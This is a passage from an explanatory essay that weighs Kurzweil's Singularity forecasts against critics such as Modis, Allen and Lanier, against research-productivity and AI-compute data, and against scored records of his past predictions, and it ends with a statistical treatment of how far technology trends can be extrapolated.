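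The result also depends on who picks the milestones. Modis suggests that advances in AI might belong to a cluster around 2033. If historians instead chose the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the internet milestone of 1995 would score 1/27, or 0.037, the highest value so far. Modis's S-curve implies 0.026 for that milestone and his exponential implies 0.071, so a score between them would not show which curve fits better.

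Modis himself raises the deeper doubt that there may have been no acceleration at all. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he thinks this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose someone lists events from 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 years ago because memory thins out in that proportion. The gaps are 45, 450 and 4,500 years, so change seems to speed up towards the present. A chronicler in the year 1500 with the same kind of memory would have drawn the same chart, with change speeding up towards 1500. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer whom Kurzweil answered in 2006, made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's milestone chart, which seems to put the Singularity close to whatever date the chart ends on. Kurzweil replied that extending the chart in this way was invalid. That reply protects the forecast, but it means the milestones only describe the past and cannot support any date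 in the future.

Kurzweil replied to Modis in *Ray Kurzweil on Modis' "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen"* (2012) but did not discuss the 28 milestones there. He objected that Modis had attacked a thesis Kurzweil never held, that every exponential trend continues forever. He wrote that the law of accelerating returns concerns basic measures of the price-performance and capacity of information technology. He dismissed most of Modis's counterexamples, such as economic output, car accidents, AIDS deaths and nuclear power, because they are not information technologies.

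This reply makes the law easier to defend but much narrower. Kurzweil had presented it as a law of evolution that covers the history of life, and Modis points out that *The Singularity Is Near* charts American economic output as an exponential. If only information technology counts, the milestones no longer count as evidence, and Kurzweil has to rely on about a century of computing history.

### How well do S-curves predict?

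Modis holds that no exponential in nature lasts, and that what looks like one is the early stage of an S-curve. He applied this idea with some success to AIDS deaths in the United States, which seemed to be growing exponentially in the 1980s. He fitted an S-curve to the figures up to 1988 and forecast that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, which is roughly what happened by 1995.

His forecasts for computing did much worse. He wrote in 2012 that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but the Pew Research Center found 93% of American adults online in 2021. He expected the share outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. By 2023, about two-thirds of the world's population was online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. He thought the number of transistors on a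 processor would grow less than eightfold. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, and Apple sold a laptop chip with 92 billion in 2023. He also expected new versions of Microsoft Windows to arrive at ever shorter intervals, as a sign that the technology was nearly exhausted, but Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than any earlier version.

These errors all come from how Modis estimates the ceiling. On an S-curve that has completed a fraction *p* of its growth, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which Modis takes as the point where people can tell the curves apart. If no one can yet see a difference, the ceiling must be at least seven times today's level. To set an upper limit, Modis adds a rule of thumb that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached about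 a tenth of its final size. In his own cases, the ceiling is no more than fourteen times the level at which the impact begins. Computing easily breaks this rule. The processor in IBM's 1981 personal computer had 29,000 transistors, and few people would deny that it mattered. Intel's processors passed fourteen times that number, about 400,000, in 1989.

Kurzweil told Modis that the number of internet users was the wrong thing to measure, because "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate". He preferred the number of bits sent, or bits per dollar. This is a fair point, and it also shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of variable, since the number of users will level off near 100% of the population but the number of bits may not level off for decades.

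Modis allowed for a second S-curve in internet use after a pause of about ten years. He believes that large S-curves consist of smaller ones, and cites Italy's railways, which the country built in three waves. Kurzweil also believes in chains of S-curves, but he thinks the chain as a whole stays exponential, while Modis thinks it levels off too. Neither can refute the other with data from the early part of the chain. In his comment on Modis's chapter, printed alongside Kurzweil's, Vinge asks what level of computing and software is sufficient for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. Leveling off would prevent the Singularity only if it happened below that level.

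### Choosing what to measure

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi questioned the computing data themselves. His *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traced how the law's meaning had changed. In 1965, Moore predicted that the number of components on the chips that were cheapest to make would double every year. He later changed the period to two years, while others put it at eighteen months and applied the law to processing power or the price of computing. Tuomi concluded that the popular versions had not held over the decades when people quoted them. His *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003) extended the criticism to Kurzweil's longer curve.

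Kurzweil replied in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003) that trends with different doubling times are all still exponential. This answers the charge that exponential growth is an illusion, but forecast dates still depend heavily on which measure is chosen. *The Singularity Is Near* lists doubling or halving times from 1.1 years, for the cost of one transistor switching once, to 5.4 years, for the size of the smallest features on a memory chip. A billionfold improvement takes about 33 years at a doubling time of 1.1 years and about 60 at the two years Kurzweil gives for transistors on Intel's processors. His list also has clock speed doubling about every three years, but it stopped rising around the time the book came out because faster chips overheated.

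The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, challenged the double exponential in particular. He compared machines by how well they performed standard tasks and found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. This supports Kurzweil on the scale of the change. But Nordhaus also found a sharp break around the Second World War, with slow improvement before it and fast improvement after. If that is right, the upward bend in Kurzweil's logarithmic plot may come from joining two straight lines of different slopes, which gives no reason to expect the line to keep bending. Kurzweil himself later described the trend since 1939 as roughly straight, which is consistent with this reading.

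Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought the problem went beyond computing. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. A pessimist, he wrote, could draw a line from Sputnik to Apollo to the space shuttle to a series of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was ending. He also imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus", a dinosaur that sees animals growing bigger and forecasts that its descendants will touch the Moon. Lanier accepted that exponential trends exist, but thought they were local and temporary, and that other processes eventually stop or absorb them.

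Kurzweil answered in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that adding more data points to his graphs made the exponential trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating machine from 1901 could offer better price-performance than one from 2001. This is a strong answer for computing, because no selection of machines could hide a trillionfold improvement, but it doesn't help decide which technologies belong on the graph. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, complains that many technologies have not followed the law of accelerating progress and that Kurzweil leaves them out.

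In transport, for example, airliners are no faster now than in the 1960s. Kurzweil argued that communication had met much of the need for travel, so no one was under pressure to invent a new paradigm. But the number of airline passengers rose from about 1.7 billion in 2000 to 4.5 billion in 2019, while video calls became cheap and common. People still wanted to travel, yet the new paradigm did not arrive. This matters because Kurzweil expects demand to produce each new paradigm when the old one runs out.

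### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted much of Kurzweil's account of hardware. But in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that scientists would need to understand how the human mind works before they could build software as capable, and that this kind of knowledge does not accelerate. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the Singularity was near.

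Plebe and Perconti (2012) put a similar idea into equations in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*. They treat intelligence as a set of separate abilities and measure how far machines fall short on each one. Research steadily narrows these gaps, but it also keeps uncovering further abilities that intelligence requires, each with its own gap. If new abilities turn up quickly enough, the total distance to human intelligence grows even while machines improve at every known ability. When Plebe and Perconti assume that later discoveries are rarer and less important, the distance stays roughly level instead of falling to zero. The model shows that a slowdown is possible but gives little evidence of how strong it would be, because the result depends on discovery rates chosen for illustration.

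Many specialists shared these doubts. In *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, Horvitz and Selman describe a 2009 meeting of leading AI researchers who were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion. They add that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. Allen had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where no one can predict the path of a single gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. He argued that individual inventions are likewise unpredictable while the overall trend is smooth. However, physicists can derive the gas laws from the mechanics of molecules, and so can say when the laws will fail. Kurzweil has no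 comparable theory of inventors and has to infer the smooth trend from the record, which weakens the comparison.

Kurzweil repeated his argument that the genome is too small to hold a very complicated design for the brain. He also denied that software improves slowly. His favourite evidence, which he also used against Modis, comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement by a factor of roughly 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

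AI has since advanced without the detailed knowledge of the brain that both sides expected it to need. Allen and Greaves may have been right that the brain gets harder to understand as research goes on, but they were wrong to think that building capable machines required that understanding.

### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have measured something close to the complexity brake across many fields. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

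growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher produces, halves about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. By the end of that period, the chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort as at the beginning, so each researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Transistor counts alone make this growth look like a law of nature, but the industry sustained it by putting in more and more research.

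Kurzweil can accept these findings, because his own model includes growing investment. They do undermine his assumption that knowledge grows in exact proportion to computing power. While research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18, the number of transistors rose by a factor of about 3 million, and 18 is roughly 3 million to the power 0.2. If *W* is the level of the technology, *S* the research effort and *c* a constant, this suggests the rule

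dW/dt = cSW^0.8

With constant effort, this is growth with an exponent below 1, which is slower than any exponential. If the industry had kept its effort at its 1971 level, under this rule chips would have become about 1,100 times better by 2014, instead of 3 million times.

Under the same rule, if machines did the research and their effective number rose in proportion to *W*, then *S* would be proportional to *W* and the exponent would become 1.8. Progress would then accelerate towards infinity until something else ran short. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that ideas get harder to find much more steeply, with a power of about 3.1 instead of 0.2. The exponent with automated research would then be 1 + 1 − 3.1 = −1.1, and growth would still slow down. Whether automation leads to an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which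 varies greatly between fields.

### Computing and AI research in the 2020s

The price-performance of computing is still improving, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula requires. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips was growing about 30% a year, which doubles it every 2.6 years. The formula predicts a doubling time of 11 months in 2023, and shorter times after that. By one estimate, the best hardware of 2023 was already a hundred times below the formula's prediction. If the 30% rate has continued, the gap has grown to between 400 and 500 times in 2026. Hardware progress has been roughly exponential, but these figures show no sign of the second level of exponential growth on which Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends.

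The computing that companies use to train AI has grown much faster. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, found a doubling time of about half a year. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this, because developers also bought far more chips and ran them for longer. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculated that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At the same rate, a single run would cost a trillion dollars by about 2035 and as much as the world's current annual output by about 2040. Growth in spending must therefore slow well before 2045, and the growth in training will slow with it unless chips or algorithms improve faster.

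Progress in algorithms is the strongest part of Kurzweil's case today. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. But this progress took a rapidly growing research effort, so it doesn't show that ideas in AI are getting easier to find.

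The best reason to expect faster progress would be evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

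According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The term refers to using AI to help build its successors.

These statements can both be true. If research problems keep getting harder, a laboratory needs more and more effort to hold a steady pace, and AI may now supply a large part of the increase. The overall pace would then look unchanged, though it would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu would be describing where the effort comes from, and DeepMind's October report would be describing the result. An intelligence explosion would require AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of the work, and the report found no such effect.

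## How accurate have Kurzweil's predictions and others like them been?

Kurzweil puts dates on his forecasts, and many of those dates have passed. The largest set comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which in 1999 described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil scored 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as right or nearly right. Two groups of volunteers scored the same predictions at 42% and 30%.

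### Marking the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil began scoring his predictions in reply to a critic, according to the science journalist John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) in IEEE Spectrum. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil objected that he had made 108 predictions for that year and that 89 were entirely correct. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. In October he published the full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which covered 147 predictions rather than 108. He rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

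Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a separate test and published the results in 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and the futurology section of Reddit. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work. Each received the statements in a random order and marked as many as they liked from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". They made 531 assessments, almost a third of which came from one volunteer who marked all 172 statements. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, made another 204. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements.

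| Who marked | Statements | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

"Right" here includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true". His percentages are shares of predictions and theirs are shares of assessments, but this makes little difference. Armstrong also averaged the 2009 assessments by volunteer, so that those who assessed the most predictions did not dominate, and got nearly the same result.

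Part of the gap comes from the rules Armstrong gave his volunteers, which he printed in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and told the volunteers not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. But he also told them to ask how a reader in 1999 would have understood each statement, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. If a statement was ambiguous, they were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil's comments on individual predictions show that he usually resolved ambiguities in his own favor.

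Kurzweil's main complaint about his critics was that they picked out his failed predictions and ignored the rest. That doesn't apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who worked through random orderings of the whole list. They may still have been biased in other ways, since they were amateurs and some may not have known that a product Kurzweil had predicted was already on sale.

Scores also depend on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil thus got half credit even though there were no intelligent roads. Driverless cars have since arrived in nearly the opposite pattern. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash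 far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but the company has paused its driverless rides on freeways.

Armstrong measured how much the volunteers who marked the predictions for 2019 disagreed by taking the standard deviation of the marks for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same mark, 1.4 if the marks were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the volunteers said "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, so there was a fair amount of disagreement. The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked them all false. These included phone calls with three-dimensional images and a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer rarely had a problem. The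 statement with the best mark was that a human underclass would still exist. The second best was a prediction that was far from obvious in 1999, that people would have nearly unbreakable encryption and still lose their privacy, with almost every move recorded in a database somewhere.

Some readers of these results suggested that Kurzweil's predictions will mostly come true, but later than he said. His picture of 2019 should fit 2029 if he is ten years early, or 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects. Armstrong has proposed scoring the same predictions again in both years. The scores will probably rise whichever idea is right, because most of the predictions describe technologies that will stay in use once they exist.

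The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher than Armstrong's volunteers. In *futurist predictions*, he graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% accurate. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business forecaster Patrick Dixon 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. So we can't infer much about a forecaster's skill from a percentage unless we also know how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, because Kurzweil's statements were so specific. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), he and his colleagues judged the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate.

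Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's forecasts from 1967 give some idea of what to expect from a good forecaster. They listed 100 technical innovations that they thought likely by the end of the century. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the forecasts, again on a five-point scale. The experts judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener forecast computers well without a law of accelerating returns, so good forecasts about computers are weak evidence for such a law.

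Kurzweil's successes also aren't quite where his theory would put them. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that Kurzweil's predictions about software had fared better than those about hardware and biology. He expected computer chips to be made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they are still made of silicon. He correctly predicted that large neural networks would be in wide use by then, though most AI researchers had little interest in them when he made the prediction.

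### How wording decides a score

Kurzweil told the TED conference in February 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear." They would be so small that people would have them in their clothing and surroundings, and displays would write images directly onto the retina. Rennie asks what Kurzweil meant by "disappear," since nobody thinks he meant that computers would cease to exist. The prediction was false if taken literally, and if he meant only that computing would move from desktop machines into phones and tablets, this was already happening when he spoke. Microsoft had released pocket and tablet versions of Windows in 2000 and 2001, and the BlackBerry smartphone and the Palm Treo had come out in 2002.

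Kurzweil scored a written version of the same prediction, that computers will be "essentially invisible: woven into our clothing, embedded in our furniture and environment". He marked it correct because people carried computers in their pockets and on their belts, manufacturers had shipped 3.8 billion embedded microprocessors in 2009, and a typical car contained at least 30. This is a better defence than Rennie allows, because computers really had spread into ordinary objects where their owners never noticed them. But it doesn't support the claim about clothing. According to Kurzweil's own source, only 25 million of the roughly 500 million processors that went into wearable products in 2009 were in clothes, and phones carried in pockets are not woven into clothing. A fair score would count about half of the prediction as correct.

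Whether Kurzweil was right that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009 depends on what counts as common. He said that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional, because manufacturers stacked layers in image sensors and some other devices. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey, which expected them to reach about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and only 6% of the rest. In his analysis, Kurzweil cited a similar forecast of 6% by 2015 as evidence in his favour. But if analysts expected such a small share in 2015, the chips can hardly have been common in 2009.

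Kurzweil read his other predictions in the same generous way. He had written that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get near a dozen, and noted that counting each core of a multi-core processor would soon raise the total. He also marked as correct his prediction that databases would hold patients' lifetime records, although only 38% of American doctors used even a partial electronic system. His reason was that he hadn't said such records would be common.

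The most generous mark went to the prediction of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" in the ten years to 2009, a period that ended in the worst recession since the 1930s. He had qualified the prediction with "despite occasional corrections" and pointed out that the American economy grew by about a fifth over the decade, but his own table shows output per person falling in 2008 and 2009. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of his views, chose a similar passage as its favourite in a Forbes review that found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

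Kurzweil's best defence is that some of his predictions came true only slightly late. He had predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated speech. In June 2009 no such product was on sale, but by December several had appeared and people were downloading them in large numbers. He argues that a short delay like this vindicates him, because his critics say that he is wrong by decades or centuries, or that the thing will never happen, and never that he will be a few years out. Many critics do make those stronger claims. But he took up forecasting because inventions fail when their timing is wrong, and Rennie observes that anyone who had planned a business around his dates for translation or self-driving cars could have been in trouble.

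Forecasters can date their predictions in ways that leave less room for dispute. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks dated his with three labels: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, and "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. He sometimes used the first two together to set a window. His *predictions scorecard* colours each label once events show whether it was right. These labels settle arguments about dates, but they would not have settled what "common" means.

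Kurzweil's earliest book predicted dates well. He wrote in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He also foresaw portable computers with wireless links to libraries and databases around the world. Rennie replies that the idea was not original, because in 1987 people in France were already using almost three million terminals on a national network, Minitel, to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers. Kurzweil therefore deserves less credit for imagination, but his forecast was still correct, and only about two million people had internet access in 1990.

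### The 2029 forecast in December 2026

The deadline for Kurzweil's most important prediction is three years away. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules are much stricter than those of most versions of the test. Each of three judges converses by text for two hours with the computer and for two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

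A program has already passed an easier version of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. The bet sets a harder test, with two hours of questions from a judge who is looking for weaknesses. The program must also hide what it does better than people. It would fail, for example, if it produced a page of original mathematics in a few seconds.

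Progress towards Kurzweil's broader forecast for 2029, a computer that can do basically anything a human can, has been uneven. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In some subjects they far exceed ordinary human ability, and in November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But at Google DeepMind in October, people still had to steer or contribute to most of the code changes that AI wrote.

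Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a more modest definition. His "minimal" artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. It need not match the best human specialists or pass for a person in conversation. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he put the chance of this arriving by then above 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. If such a system arrived in 2027, it might still be unable to do "anything a human can", and Kurzweil could still lose his bet with Kapor.

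Even so, Kurzweil's date now looks moderate, though it did not when he chose it. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, replied to him in *The Reality Club* (2002), agreeing that human-level AI would come but objecting to any date because it needed fundamental new ideas. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the most popular answers to when a computer would pass the Turing test were 25 and 50 years. The first answer means 2031, so a good number of specialists were already close to Kurzweil's date in 2006. Legg's agreement with Kurzweil is not entirely independent, because Legg has said that he formed his forecast after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

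McCarthy's objection was about the kind of work that remained. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind", which means steady work and money, from "insight". They argue that people can predict grind fairly well, because the efforts of many engineers average out, as in Moore's law, but that no one can say when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, for which no one could sensibly give a date. A forecast based on computing power treats AI as grind, so it is valid only if no missing insight delays the work. AI researchers did need new ideas after 1999, including the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. They found them soon enough that Kurzweil's date may hold, and machines have now begun to produce insights of their own.

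Kurzweil deserves less credit for the reasoning behind the date, which he derived from how much computing a fixed sum would buy. By his formula, $1,000 should buy about eleven human brains' worth of computing in 2026. If hardware is 400 to 500 times behind the formula, $1,000 buys about a fortieth of one brain's worth. AI developers made up the difference by spending far more.

If no AI passes the Turing test by 2029, the argument about wording will start again. Kurzweil made a film in which an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but says that his vision of the future would have been "essentially correct". An error of four years would indeed be small compared with McCarthy's range of five to 500 years.

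### Do forecasters save themselves?

Critics also question forecasters' motives for choosing a date. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about people who expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that she had plotted the date each of them predicted for this technology against the year he would turn seventy, and that the two matched every time. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope among people who believed in the Singularity. Kevin Kelly named the pattern after Maes and Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. He proposed a Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. The "point" is the latest date a prediction can give and still fall within that lifetime.

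Maes did not keep her original data. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity himself and found that only half, rather than most, fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even on the generous assumption that everyone would live to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version, in which the predicted date falls close to the forecaster's death. They had 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive, and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year band, or about three fewer predictions.

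AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* took a different approach to an edited version of the same data, measuring the correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted times to AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, and the correlation would be close to −1. It was actually −0.017, which is practically no relationship.

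These tests don't refute the whole claim, because they don't count how many predictions fell anywhere within the predictor's lifetime, as Kelly's wording requires. AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, but that copying a mind, which Maes had asked about, might. Kurzweil's Singularity is closer to her subject because he expects people to merge with the machines.

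His own dates fit the pattern badly. He will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so he can expect to see the Singularity only if medicine lengthens his life, as he thinks it will. A lower threshold for the Singularity, no more arbitrary than his, would have put it in the late 2030s, which he would be more likely to live to see. In any case, a forecaster's hopeful motive is a reason to check the calculation, but it can't show that the calculation is wrong.

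About 36% of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That is near enough to attract interest but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. Kurzweil is an exception because he has kept to 2029 since 1999, so his predicted date has gone from thirty years away to three.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, wrongly, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake. The test of the Maes–Garreau law did not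 use that column.

### How far ahead can anyone extrapolate a trend?

Kurzweil regards his graphs as perhaps more important than any list of predictions, and researchers have tested such trend forecasts on many technologies at once. They use a method called hindcasting, in which they choose a past date, fit a trend to the data available then, extend it, and compare the result with what happened.

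Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared several rules for forecasting progress in 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, while Wright's law predicts that they fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, that Moore's law was "not far behind", and that technological progress is forecastable.

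Moore's law and Wright's law do about equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every two years and costs fall by 20% with each doubling, costs also fall by about 11% a year, so both rules describe the same curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule gives a large error, the other usually gives a similar error in the same direction. Their forecasts differ only when production stops growing at its old rate. Under Moore's law, costs then keep falling as before, while under Wright's law they fall more and more slowly. Past data can't show whether time or effort drives the improvement, which matters a great deal for forecasts that extend past the point where spending can keep growing.

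Some of these tests favour optimists. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes one that compared experts' forecasts with both rules on six energy technologies. Costs fell faster than any of the methods predicted. In another test, researchers fitted Moore's law to processor data from 1970 to 2014, and all the processors of the next four years fell within the predicted range.

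Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift and test the idea on 53 technologies. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Let *K* be the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of years of past data and *t* the number of years ahead. If the shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

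K²(t + t²/m)

The formula has two parts because forecasts go wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add up, and *t* years of them have a total variance of K²t. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* years of data, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. The error in that estimate recurs every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and has a variance of K²t²/m. Once *t* is greater than *m*, the drift error adds more variance than the shocks do.

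About two in three outcomes fall within one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the forecast. Because the formula uses logarithms, this range runs from the forecast divided by a factor to the forecast multiplied by the same factor. The table uses K = 0.15, a shock of roughly 15% a year.

| Years ahead | Factor with 20 years of data | Factor with 100 years of data |
|---|---|---|
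| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 39 | 8.3 |
| 300 | 33,000 | 180 |

With twenty years of data, a forecast for ten years ahead is useful. For a hundred years ahead, the likely range runs from 1/39 of the forecast to 39 times it. For three hundred years ahead, the top of the range is about a billion times the bottom. Kurzweil's records for computing go back a century, and with that much data the range grows far more slowly.

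The best statistical argument for Kurzweil's method is that a large error in predicting how powerful computers will be can be a small error in predicting when they will reach that power. If price-performance doubles every two years, a factor of 39 is a little over five doublings, so a forecaster looking a century ahead would get the date wrong by about eleven years. For a technology that improves by 10% a year, the same factor means an error of nearly forty years.

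But the argument holds only if the drift stays the same, and his computing forecasts did not meet that condition. With K = 0.15 and a century of data, one standard deviation over the 26 years from 2000 to 2026 is a factor of about 2.4. Hardware has fallen behind his formula by a factor of several hundred, far more than shocks of that size could produce, so the double exponential was probably the wrong curve.

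Farmer and Lafond's model also allows the cost of a technology to keep falling at the same average rate indefinitely, so the factors in the table are the errors to expect if the trend never stops. Doubling every two years for three centuries would multiply the price-performance of computing by about 10⁴⁵, and a forecaster can't use the formula to determine whether that is possible.

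## How does the Singularity support predictions about the far future?

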